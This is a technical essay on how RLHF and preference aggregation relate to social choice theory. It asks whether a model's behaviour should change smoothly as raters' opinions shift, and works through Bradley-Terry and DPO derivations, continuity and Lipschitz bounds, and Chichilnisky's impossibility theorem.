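# Should an AI model's behaviour change smoothly when its raters change their minds?

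## What does it mean for a model's behaviour to follow rater opinion smoothly?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. A person, the rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many such judgments to train the model to produce more answers of the kind raters preferred. Recent models still depend partly on this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the last stage of training. Another language model can also do the judging, which is easier to scale, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the trained model may inherit the judge's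 biases.

Raters disagree, and they change their minds. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on their first short story. Answer A is blunt and answer B is gentle. This month 51 per cent of raters prefer A, and next month 49 per cent do. The trained model might become very slightly gentler, or it might switch from always blunt to always gentle. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, the first kind of response is called continuity. The theory applies because, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, fitting one model to raters who really disagree involves both statistical estimation and deciding how much each rater's view counts.

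### From raters to a trained policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. The result serves as the reference model. It then writes pairs of answers, raters choose between them, and developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. In the last phase they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from the reference model. The trained model is, mathematically, a policy: a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. (In production this is rarely a single pass. Developers keep updating the comparisons and the reward model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.)

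The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a rater picks A over B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to both scores changes nothing. To fit the scores, developers minimise the loss

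$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons, $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the answer the rater chose and $y^-$ the other one.

For the short story this is easy to solve by hand. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer A, and let $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$. The average loss per comparison is $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, and its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$. The minimum therefore lies where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which means

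$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 60–40 split gives about 0.41. These values assume plenty of comparisons and a reward model that can give A and B any scores. A real reward model scores every answer with the same set of parameters, so the fit for one pair also depends on the other pairs.

In the last phase, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

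$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ back in. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and since a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum comes at $\pi = \pi^*$. (Readers who compare sources should watch the notation: Halpern and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity.)

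Putting the two results together for A and B gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model is equally likely to produce either answer and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A with probability exactly $p$. A smaller $\beta$ makes this probability change more steeply with $p$ near an even split. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

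Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward in terms of the policy, $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. The $Z$ terms cancel in a comparison of two answers, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons in one step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls such methods direct-alignment algorithms, meaning that they optimise the RLHF objective directly from preference data.

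### Aggregation rules and their axioms

The whole route from raters to policy is an example of an aggregation rule. A profile is the list of all raters' preferences at one time, $(P_1, \dots, P_n)$ for $n$ raters, and an aggregation rule $F$ turns a profile into one collective preference, reward or policy. Lauwers (1999), in *Topological Social Choice*, sets out three conditions on such rules from the work of the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, who started this branch of the theory in the early 1980s:

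- Anonymity means that the outcome does not depend on which rater holds which preference. If $\tau$ is any reordering of the raters, $F(P_1,\dots,P_n) = F(P_{\tau(1)},\dots,P_{\tau(n)})$.
- Unanimity means that if all raters have the same preference, that preference is the outcome: $F(Q,\dots,Q) = Q$.
- Continuity means that the outcome changes as little as one likes if the change in the profile is small enough. For a profile $P$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $\delta > 0$ such that any profile $P'$ within distance $\delta$ of $P$ has an outcome within distance $\varepsilon$ of $F(P)$.

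Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal proved that for some spaces of preferences, no rule can satisfy all three conditions for every number of raters, even though each condition sounds mild.

Continuity is a yes-or-no property and puts no limit on how fast the outcome may change. The Lipschitz constant does. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$D(F(P), F(P')) \le L \cdot d(P, P')$$

holds for all pairs of profiles, where $d$ measures distance between profiles and $D$ distance between outcomes. A rule with a finite $L$ is always continuous, but the reverse fails. The fitted reward gap $\log(p/(1-p))$ is continuous for all $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, yet it has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it grows ever more steeply as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

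When the outcome is a policy, a natural choice for $D$ is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of answers:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi') = \max_{S}\,|\pi(S) - \pi'(S)| = \tfrac12\sum_y |\pi(y) - \pi'(y)|.$$

When a prompt has only two possible answers, the total variation distance is the size of the change in the probability of A. A distance of 0.02 means that the model's behaviour differs in at most about 2 of every 100 replies to that prompt.

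The axioms come from voting theory and apply only loosely to model training. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and a full ballot from every voter. But a rater compares only a few pairs, often from a hand-picked set of prompts, and the reward model must then score answers that nobody has rated. They therefore restate unanimity to require that if every rater values one answer above another by more than some margin, the learned scores should differ in the same way, even for answers outside the training data.

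For the short story, a majority policy gives A whenever $p$ is above one half and B whenever it is below, while a proportional policy gives A with probability $p$. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) discuss the general form of the proportional policy, called random dictatorship, which picks one rater at random and gives that rater's favourite. If five sixths of raters favour A, it gives A with probability 5/6.

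Both policies are anonymous, and both always give A when every rater prefers A. However, if $p$ falls from 0.501 to 0.499, the proportional policy moves by only 0.002 in total variation, while the majority policy moves by 1, the maximum. The proportional policy's Lipschitz constant with respect to $p$ is 1. When $p$ is exactly one half, the majority policy needs an extra rule. Brandl and colleagues note that no deterministic choice between two evenly supported options meets basic standards of fairness.

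### Two kinds of small change

Whether a rule is continuous depends on which profiles of rater preferences count as close. In the extreme case, which Lauwers describes, no two different preferences count as close, so every rule is continuous. With infinitely many raters, the choice of closeness also determines whether a suitable rule exists. *Topological Aggregation of Preferences The Case of a Continuum of Agents* (1994) reports that for a countable infinity of raters, no rule is continuous, anonymous and unanimous under one standard notion of closeness, but such rules exist under another.

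For model training, two notions matter. Every rater may shift slightly, or a few raters may reverse their view entirely. To compare them, give each rater $i$ a strength of preference $x_i$ between $-1$ (B is far better) and $+1$ (A is far better). Then the two distances are

$$d_1 = \max_i |x_i - x_i'|, \qquad d_2 = \frac{\text{number of raters with } x_i \ne x_i'}{n}.$$

If one rater in a million goes from $+1$ to $-1$, $d_1$ is 2, its maximum, and $d_2$ is one millionth. If all million raters move by 0.02, $d_1$ is 0.02 and $d_2$ is 1.

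The classical theorems mostly concern the first distance. Lauwers begins with a distance between two individual preferences, and for a finite group two profiles are close only when each person's preference has barely moved. The second distance applies when a small share of raters judge differently. Brandl and colleagues work in that setting, representing a profile by the fraction of the population that holds each preference. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) study the limiting case by adding a single comparison with a tiny weight to the training data and tracking how the fitted model changes. They consider this fairly close to practice because real training sets contain so many comparisons.

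A rule can be smooth in one sense and not in the other. The table shows the largest possible change in the probability of A under each of four rules. The last two rules set the probability of A to $(1+m)/2$, where $m$ is the median of the strengths in one rule and the mean in the other.

| Rule | Every rater's strength moves by at most $\varepsilon$ | A share $\delta$ of raters reverses |
|---|---|---|
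| Majority | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional | 1 | $\delta$ |
| Median strength | $\varepsilon/2$ | 1 |
| Mean strength | $\varepsilon/2$ | $\delta$ |

The median satisfies all three of Chichilnisky's conditions, yet it can let one rater in 101 reverse the model's behaviour. With 51 raters at $+1$ and 50 at $-1$, the median is $+1$, so the model always gives A. If one rater in the larger camp switches to $-1$, the median becomes $-1$ and the model always gives B. The median is still continuous in the classical sense, because it can never move further than the rater who moves most. It is also anonymous and unanimous.

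The proportional rule has the opposite problem. If all raters lean towards A by 0.01 and then lean towards B by 0.01, the share $p$ choosing A falls from 1 to 0 and the policy flips, although nobody has changed their mind by much. This requires raters to always choose the option they prefer, however slight the preference. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a nearly indifferent rater chooses almost at random, and this noise makes the collective result smoother. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so if no rater's underlying reward gap moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the expected share choosing A moves by at most $\varepsilon/4$.

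A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, so developers usually can't tell from comparisons whether raters are indifferent or divided. Halpern and colleagues observe that with one comparison per rater, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that splits evenly into two strongly opposed camps. If everyone's opinion drifted slightly, the indifferent population's preferences could change a lot, while the divided population's would hardly change.

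### Jumps and steep slopes

The majority policy jumps at one half, so any change in $p$ that crosses that point, however small, changes the behaviour completely. A steep but continuous policy may look much the same to an observer. For example, a policy that never gives A when $p$ is below 0.49, always gives A when it is above 0.51, and rises in a straight line between the two is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 50. Under this policy, a fall in $p$ from 0.501 to 0.499 lowers the probability of A by 0.1, and a change of one millionth in $p$ changes it by at most 0.00005.

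Voting theorists often use a weaker idea of continuity, which majority rule satisfies. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) traces it to H. Peyton Young and Roger Myerson. In Myerson's version, a sufficiently large group of voters should decide the outcome, and a negligibly small group should at most break ties. Majority rule meets this condition because it allows every outcome at an even split, and the last few voters select one. The axiom therefore permits the jump at issue for a trained model, and a theorem about "continuous" voting rules may not establish whether behaviour changes gradually.

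As the formulas describe it, the pipeline for A and B has no jump for any $\beta$ above zero, as long as $p$ stays strictly between 0 and 1. But developers can introduce a jump before the fitting begins. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the raters' split on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice and treat the minority's choices as noise. A pair on which 501 of 1,000 raters chose A then enters the training data exactly like a pair on which 999 did, and if two of those 501 raters switch to B, the label changes to B.

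With a finite panel, a continuous policy can behave just like one that jumps. Suppose the steep policy rises only between 0.4999 and 0.5001. It is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 5,000. But 1,001 raters can never produce a share inside that range, because 500 of them make 0.4995 and 501 make 0.5005. One rater's reversal takes the model from never giving A to always giving it, just as under majority rule. For a panel of that size, it is of little use to know that the policy is continuous, and more important to know how far one reversal can move the model.

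## Why want smooth change, and when is a jump the right response?

Any limit on how far one rater can move a model also makes the model slower to change when that rater is right, so a developer needs a reason to want smoothness. There are four in the literature: tolerance of mistakes, protection against dishonest raters, stability, and privacy. These reasons justify quite different amounts of smoothness.

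### What smoothness is good for

Lauwers defends continuity on the grounds that it makes collective decisions tolerant of small errors in reported preferences. If preferences vary along a continuum, two of them can be too similar for any observer to tell apart, and it would be odd for the collective decision to depend heavily on which one somebody reported.

Raters do make mistakes, but random mistakes do less damage to a rule that jumps than one might expect. Suppose every rater marks the wrong answer by accident with probability $e$. If the true share preferring A is $p$, the expected recorded share $p'$ satisfies

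$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

If raters slip 5 per cent of the time, a true share of 52 per cent becomes a recorded share of 51.8 per cent. As long as the slip rate $e$ is below one half, such slips shrink the majority's lead without reversing it, so a majority policy stays the same if there are enough raters. Errors that all lean one way can produce the wrong majority, and so can small panels. If 50.1 per cent of a large population prefer A and a developer samples 1,000 of them, the recorded share has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and B wins in nearly half of all samples. The majority policy then depends mostly on who happened to be on the panel, while the proportional policy is typically off by a point or two.

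If the developer only counts how many people get the answer they prefer, picking B by mistake does very little harm, because it disappoints just 0.2 per cent more of the population. Under a majority policy, the share of people who get the answer they prefer is $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is continuous even where the behaviour jumps. The argument from error therefore needs the further premise that either the change of behaviour itself does harm, for instance to users who relied on the old behaviour, or the losers lose much more than the winners gain.

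Raters may also be dishonest. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) consider votes in which each person scores only a few of many alternatives, as on a recommendation platform. They want a cap $L$ on how much one voter can change any alternative's score, so that $F$ malicious voters can shift it by at most $F \cdot L$. With $L = 0.01$, twenty malicious voters can shift a score by at most 0.2.

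Continuity in the classical sense provides no such cap. The median, as the previous section showed, is continuous and can still let one rater in 101 reverse the outcome. Lauwers reports a more extreme result for preferences that one can represent as directions, that is, as points on a sphere. Take any continuous rule under which the collective prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Exactly one person can then obtain any outcome at all, whatever the others report, if necessary by lying. (The economist Nicholas Baigent counts a result of this kind among the field's main findings in *Topological theories of social choice* (2010).)

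Allouah and colleagues prove that neither the mean nor the median meets their condition. A single extreme score can move the mean by any amount, and under both rules one voter controls the score of an alternative that nobody else has rated. Limiting the range of scores solves only the first problem. The second probably matters more for preference data, where many answers get very few judgments.

A cap has the drawback of limiting honest experts too. If twenty toxicologists on a large panel notice that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, they have the same influence as twenty trolls.

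Allouah and colleagues mention systems that would lose credibility if their results were volatile. A model that reversed its advice after every small movement in the polls would be hard to trust. When raters are almost evenly split, a majority policy may reverse its answer from one month to the next, though every user gets the same answer at any one time. The proportional policy barely changes between releases in that situation, but it gives opposite answers to different users who ask the same question on the same day.

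A developer can also get stability from a rule that jumps, by keeping the current behaviour until at least 55 per cent of raters want the other one. Noise will rarely carry a large panel's share all the way from 45 to 55 per cent and back. (Strictly speaking this isn't an aggregation rule, because the outcome depends on the model's past behaviour as well as on the current profile.)

Privacy requires very little smoothness. Differential privacy, the usual formal standard, requires that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any result by at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, for a chosen $\varepsilon$. Allouah and colleagues explain that any rule with their cap can meet this standard if the developer adds random noise in proportion to $L$. Without noise, even a very smooth rule can reveal someone's vote, because anybody who knows the exact average and all the other votes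 can work it out.

A very steep rule can be private if it includes noise. Suppose majority rule adds Laplace noise of scale 1 (a random number that is usually between $-3$ and $3$) to A's lead in votes before declaring the winner. Removing one rater changes the lead by 1, so the rule is private with $\varepsilon = 1$. But A wins with probability above 0.9999 when it leads by ten votes. Even on a panel of a million, the policy goes from almost certainly B to almost certainly A as A's lead moves from $-10$ to $10$. Privacy therefore limits the effect of one rater but puts almost no limit on the effect of one per cent of them.

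### Close in what sense?

An older objection is that continuity means nothing until someone justifies a notion of closeness, which mathematicians call a topology. The extreme notion from the previous section, which makes every rule continuous, is the discrete topology. Lauwers considers it natural for an election with a few candidates, where any two are plainly different people. He finds Chichilnisky's demand reasonable when the options form a continuum.

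In 1990, the economists Michel Le Breton and José Ramón Uriarte replaced Chichilnisky's notion of closeness with one called closed convergence, and obtained rules that satisfied all her conditions. They justified the choice on the grounds that economists who study markets commonly use closed convergence. Baigent and Huang (1990), in *Topological Social Choice: Reply to Le Breton and Uriarte*, answered that common use is not a justification. Closed convergence makes sense in market theory, they explained, because it treats people's preferences as similar when their purchases would be similar under every budget. Social choice theory has no counterpart to the purchases. A preference there may be a view about how well off society would be under various arrangements, and no individual gets to choose between those arrangements. Baigent and Huang found Chichilnisky's own topologies equally hard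 to justify, since those topologies rely on smooth preferences and no problem in social choice seemed to need smoothness.

Le Breton and Uriarte (1990), in *Topological social choice: A rejoinder*, replied that they had never rejected Chichilnisky's approach and had only examined how sensitive her theorem was to modelling choices. Chichilnisky's own answer, in Lauwers's summary, was that social choice theory would gain from closer ties to the rest of economics, and that people should use topological methods if they helped with that. That explains why an economist might like the method, but it doesn't show that any particular distance is right. A better reply is to show that the choice of distance makes no difference. Chichilnisky (1991), in *Social choice and the closed convergence topology*, did this for three families of preferences in which each person has a single favourite point. All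 three allow rules that satisfy her conditions under both her original topology and closed convergence.

Baigent and Huang wanted to measure change by counting disagreements instead of using topology. The distance between two rankings is then the number of pairs they order differently. For example, A, B, C differs from A, C, B on one pair and from C, B, A on all three. They also noticed that if Ann switches from A to B while Ben switches from B to A, an anonymous rule must give the same outcome as before, but the classical distance puts the two profiles far apart because it compares each person's old ranking with their new one. Baigent had already shown that Chichilnisky's impossibility result still holds when the distance ignores names. Only a distance that ignores names makes sense for a developer who hires new raters every few months, because the people on this month's panel have no counterparts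 on the last one.

Baigent and Huang's objection is much weaker for model training, because the data are raters' choices, which show their preferences. It seems reasonable to call two raters close if they would pick the same answer in nearly all comparisons. Anybody can also sample the model's replies, but the measure of change in those replies needs more care than it usually gets. Total variation distance treats a change from a refusal to a reworded refusal as just as large as a change to full compliance. A developer who wants small changes for users' sake needs a distance that counts differences users would care about.

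### Constant rules, thresholds and blends

Once the developer has chosen a distance, a rule that ignores the raters and always produces the same policy is perfectly smooth. Lauwers gives this constant map as an example of a continuous and anonymous rule. Continuity is therefore only worth having if the rule must also respond to the raters in some way. Allouah and colleagues add two such requirements. Their rule must recover a preference that all voters share, once enough of them have taken part. In that case, the final scores of some pair of alternatives must also differ by at least 1, which stops a designer from meeting the cap by shrinking every score towards zero.

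Suppose there are two possible answers, and let $f(p)$ be the probability that the model gives answer A when a share $p$ of raters prefers it. If the model always gives the answer that all raters prefer, then $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$, so the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is at least 1. If it equals 1, then $f(p) \le p$ and $1 - f(p) \le 1 - p$, which together give $f(p) = p$. The proportional policy is therefore the smoothest one, by this measure, that respects unanimity.

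The proportional policy also gives fewer people the answer they prefer. At $p = 0.9$, it does so for $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ per cent of people, compared with 90 per cent under a majority policy. Defenders of majority rule can add that a vote has a threshold in order to produce one decision that everybody knows and can plan around. That argument is weaker where people don't all need the same decision. An election must fill one seat, but a model writes millions of replies and can give a minority its share of them. Nobody is obviously wronged if some short stories get blunt feedback and others get gentle feedback.

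For other questions, dividing replies in proportion to raters' preferences makes little sense. Say a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A says yes and gives doses, while answer B declines and refers the user to a pharmacist. If 54 per cent of raters prefer A, the proportional policy gives doses to 54 of every 100 users at random, although the raters wanted either all users to get them or none. Nor would the proportions last, because a user who is refused can ask again. If each reply is an independent draw, only $0.46^3$, or about 10 per cent, of users would still be without doses after three attempts.

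A blend within a single reply can be worse still, since both camps may rank an answer like "A small amount is probably fine" last. But some intermediate answers are good. The model could explain the known risk, list the warning signs, and say which details the user should check with a pharmacist. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2025 when, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it replaced its guidance on refusals with an approach called "safe completion". It expects this to make replies near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. The model can move through a sensible middle course as opinion shifts, but if there isn't one, a jump from one coherent policy to the other is probably better than anything in between.

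A cap on individual influence may also limit how well a rule can follow a majority. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that when votes are sparse, no rule with their cap can always recover a preference that a majority of sufficiently active voters share.

### Why did the raters move?

Suppose the share preferring A on the medical question falls from 54 to 47 per cent between January and June, with 1,000 raters each time. The fall has at least four possible explanations, which call for different responses.

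The fall could be noise, though a difference of 7 points in either direction would turn up less than one time in 500 if nothing had changed. The difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a drop of 2 points would mean very little. When noise can explain a drop, the model's behaviour shouldn't change. A smooth rule gets this roughly right, since it moves only as far as the noise does, but pooling several months of data would do better.

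The overall share of raters who prefer A may also change because the developer hired different people. Suppose 60 per cent of one group prefer A and 40 per cent of another do. If the first group supplied 70 per cent of the raters in January and 35 per cent in June, the overall share falls from 54 to 47 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. The developer should weight the groups as before, which brings the figure back to 54 per cent, unless the model's users have changed in the same way as the panel.

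A real change of opinion is the case that best suits a smooth response. Perhaps raters have read a lot about people who treat themselves badly with AI advice, and have come to value caution more. If the model's behaviour is supposed to reflect what people value, it should move when they do, and a small movement in opinion gives no reason for a large one in behaviour. (The trouble with lotteries still applies, so a developer might reasonably prefer a threshold or a middle answer here.)

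Finally, someone may have discovered a relevant fact. Suppose a drug regulator announces in June that the combination damages the kidneys. At first only 20 of the 540 raters who favoured A have seen the announcement. They switch, and A's share falls from 54 to 52 per cent. Under the proportional policy, the probability of A falls by 2 points, and 52 users in every 100 still get harmful advice. The model should immediately stop giving answer A to anyone, even if no rater has heard the news.

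Whether this last case is a counterexample to continuity depends on what counts as an input. If the rule takes both the raters' preferences and the medical evidence as inputs, then the preferences changed slightly and the evidence changed a great deal. Such a rule can be smooth in the preferences for any fixed body of evidence and still jump when the evidence changes. Facts of this kind should reach the model by some route other than a count of raters, because in a count, the 20 raters who know something look the same as a 2 per cent shift in taste.

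Comparisons alone can't separate these explanations, since all of them lower a percentage. Asking the same raters again would help to rule out a change of panel. Asking for reasons helps to distinguish the other explanations, though people's stated reasons aren't always their real ones. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) paired contested prompts with written criteria from the crowd, so that developers can inspect why people preferred an answer as well as which one they preferred. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that weren't used to produce them. In the medical case, a new criterion such as "warns about kidney damage" would suggest that raters had learned a fact, while "doesn't encourage people to skip the doctor" would suggest that their values had changed.

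### Rules that change in steps

Developers also turn public opinion into model behaviour by writing rules, which are not designed to make behaviour change smoothly. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed 5 to 20 prompts each, ranking four possible answers to every prompt and explaining their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

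Researchers and an automated system turned the largest disagreements into proposed edits, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. This process isn't continuous, because an edit either goes into the text or doesn't, but no percentage triggers an edit automatically. The reviewers also weighed risks that individual rankings could not reveal, such as mass manipulation, and OpenAI was less willing to change rules with higher authority. So a good argument from a few participants might have changed a rule, even though a one-point swing among them would probably have changed nothing. The process could in principle respond well to a discovered fact, but outsiders have to trust the reviewers' judgment, and OpenAI itself lists legitimacy among the project's limitations.

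The October 2026 revision of the Spec includes a step. The Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule, but a user can override a user-level one by explicit instruction. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the rule on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of a model's actions, moved from root level to user level. There is no halfway point between the two. But a step in the text need not produce a step in behaviour. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged this one to make no functional difference, given what users could already do.

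The same revision made the Spec less like a list of rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, so that models can use judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style, kept firmer defaults on matters such as objectivity, and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. That seems sensible, because gradual adjustment suits style, which has many acceptable intermediate settings and few facts to discover.

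Weighing values against each other could make behaviour change more gradually than a fixed rule would, but it also makes the point where behaviour switches harder to identify. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that its worked examples often use hard prompts near an important decision boundary. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. If so, training will determine where the boundary falls, without anyone having written it down.

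All of these changes reach users in steps, because developers release models one at a time and, as OpenAI acknowledges, training can lag behind the text. Continuity limits the size of each step relative to the change in the raters' views, but not the total change. If the probability of answering the medical question fell by half a point with every monthly release, no single update would attract attention, but after ten years the model would have gone from answering 60 per cent of the time to never answering. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for publishing rules, because they constrain change by forcing it to be explicit. Users can see an edit to a rule and object to it, but they can't easily do that with a slow drift.

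## What does Chichilnisky's theorem prove?

Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, proved that in the simplest case, where the possible preferences form a sphere, no aggregation rule for two or more raters is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. For such preferences, a rule that changes smoothly as raters change their minds must give them unequal weight or sometimes override them when they all agree. She traced the problem partly to the shape of the space of preferences. Votes, like raters' comparisons, leave out strength of preference, and the space of preferences without strengths can have a hole in it.

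### Preferences as directions

Take feedback on a short story again, and let it vary in two respects, bluntness and length. Every possible answer is then a point $a = (a_1, a_2)$ in the plane. A rater with a linear preference values each quality at a fixed rate, $g = (g_1, g_2)$, and prefers $a$ to $b$ whenever $g \cdot a > g \cdot b$. Doubling both rates changes no comparison, so only the direction of $g$ matters, and a single point on a circle of radius 1 can represent it. A rater at 0 degrees wants blunter feedback and doesn't care about length. At 90 degrees a rater wants longer feedback, at 180 gentler, and at 270 shorter. With three qualities the preferences form an ordinary sphere, and with $\ell+1$ qualities they form the sphere $S^\ell$. (A rater who is indifferent between all answers has $g = 0$ and therefore no direction. The theorem leaves this case out.)

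Linear preferences are crude, because a rater at 0 degrees always wants blunter feedback. Chichilnisky's general model lets a rater's arrow differ from one answer to another, as long as it never vanishes, but the impossibility remains. Lauwers explains that one can take any rule for this larger space, apply it only to linear preferences, and look at the collective arrow at one chosen answer. This gives a rule on the sphere, which satisfies the three axioms if the original rule did. So if no rule on the sphere can satisfy them, no rule for the larger space can either.

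### Two raters on a circle

An obvious candidate is to add up the raters' arrows and rescale the sum to length 1:

$$F(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \frac{p_1+\dots+p_n}{\|p_1+\dots+p_n\|}.$$

If one rater is at 0 degrees and the other at 179, the rule points to 89.5 degrees. If the second rater moves to 181, it points to 270.5. The second rater has moved by only 2 degrees and still wants gentler feedback, but the collective preference has gone from longer feedback to shorter. The two raters almost cancel each other out on bluntness, so the second rater's slight preference about feedback length determines the direction. At 179 degrees, the plain average of the two arrows has a length of about 0.009, and rescaling multiplies it by about 115.

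When the raters are exactly opposed, the sum is zero and the formula gives no direction. Choosing a direction for this case by hand doesn't make the rule continuous, because the outcomes approach 90 degrees from one side and 270 degrees from the other.

Lauwers describes rules that satisfy two of the axioms and fail the third. The constant rule from the previous section fails only unanimity. Another option is to write each direction as a number from 0 up to 360 and take the mean or median. Both are anonymous and unanimous, but they are discontinuous where the numbering starts. Raters at 1 and 359 degrees differ by only 2 degrees, but their mean is 180. If the second rater moves 2 degrees, past 0 to 1, the mean jumps to 1.

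Lauwers's third example works for two raters:

$$F(p_1,p_2) = \nu\big(d\,p_1 + (2-d)\,p_2\big), \qquad d = \|p_1-p_2\|,$$

where $\nu$ rescales an arrow to length 1. The weights depend on how far apart the raters are. When they nearly agree, $d$ is close to 0 and rater 2 gets almost all the weight. When they are exactly opposed, $d = 2$ and rater 1 decides alone. The sum inside the brackets is never zero, so the rule is continuous. It is also unanimous, but it isn't anonymous, because swapping two opposed raters reverses the outcome.

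### Counting turns

No formula can satisfy all three axioms. The proof counts how many times the outcome goes round the circle when one rater's direction turns slowly through 360 degrees and the other raters stay fixed. The outcome ends where it started, so under a continuous rule it makes a whole number of turns. This number is the degree of the map from that rater's direction to the outcome. It is 1 for a dictator and 0 for a rater whom the rule ignores, and it can also be negative or larger than 1.

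1. A rater's degree is the same wherever the other raters are. If the others move gradually, the path of the outcome changes gradually, and a whole number can't change gradually without staying the same.
2. If all raters turn together, the outcome makes $d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n$ turns, where $d_i$ is rater $i$'s degree. For two raters, draw the profiles as a square with one rater's angle on each axis. Turning together follows the diagonal. One can bend the diagonal continuously, keeping its ends in place, until it runs along the bottom edge and then up the side. On that path rater 1 makes a full turn first and rater 2 makes one afterwards. Bending doesn't change the number of turns.
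3. Unanimity requires the outcome to follow the raters exactly when they turn together, so the total is 1.
4. Anonymity makes all the degrees equal to some whole number $d$, so $nd = 1$. This is impossible for any $n$ above 1.

The same four steps apply on higher-dimensional spheres, where the degree is the number of times a map wraps the sphere around itself. The table shows the arithmetic for some two-rater rules on the circle.

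| Rule | Degrees | Total | Axiom it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same direction | 0 and 0 | 0 | Unanimity |
| Sum of the two angles | 1 and 1 | 2 | Unanimity |
| Rater 1's direction | 1 and 0 | 1 | Anonymity |
| Lauwers's weighted rule | 1 and 0 | 1 | Anonymity |
| Rescaled sum of arrows | none | none | Continuity |

On the circle, every anonymous and unanimous rule has some profile near which arbitrarily small changes move the outcome by at least 120 degrees, so a developer can't keep both properties by accepting a very small jump. Suppose instead that tiny changes in the profile always moved the outcome by less than 120 degrees. We could then sample the outcome at closely spaced profiles and join successive outcomes by the shorter arc. The three arcs around any small triangle of profiles could not add up to a full turn, so the bending argument would work as before.

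But the theorem doesn't show how often a panel will be near such a profile. With the rescaled sum, a small change in the raters' directions can cause a large change in the outcome only when the arrows almost cancel. Even if 1,000 raters pick directions at random, their arrows typically add up to a length of about 28. One rater's reversal changes the sum by at most 2, which turns a sum of that length by at most about 4 degrees. If the raters have any clear common direction, the effect is much smaller. The outcome could turn further if a small group reversed together, or if someone deliberately brought the panel close to cancellation.

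### Spaces without holes

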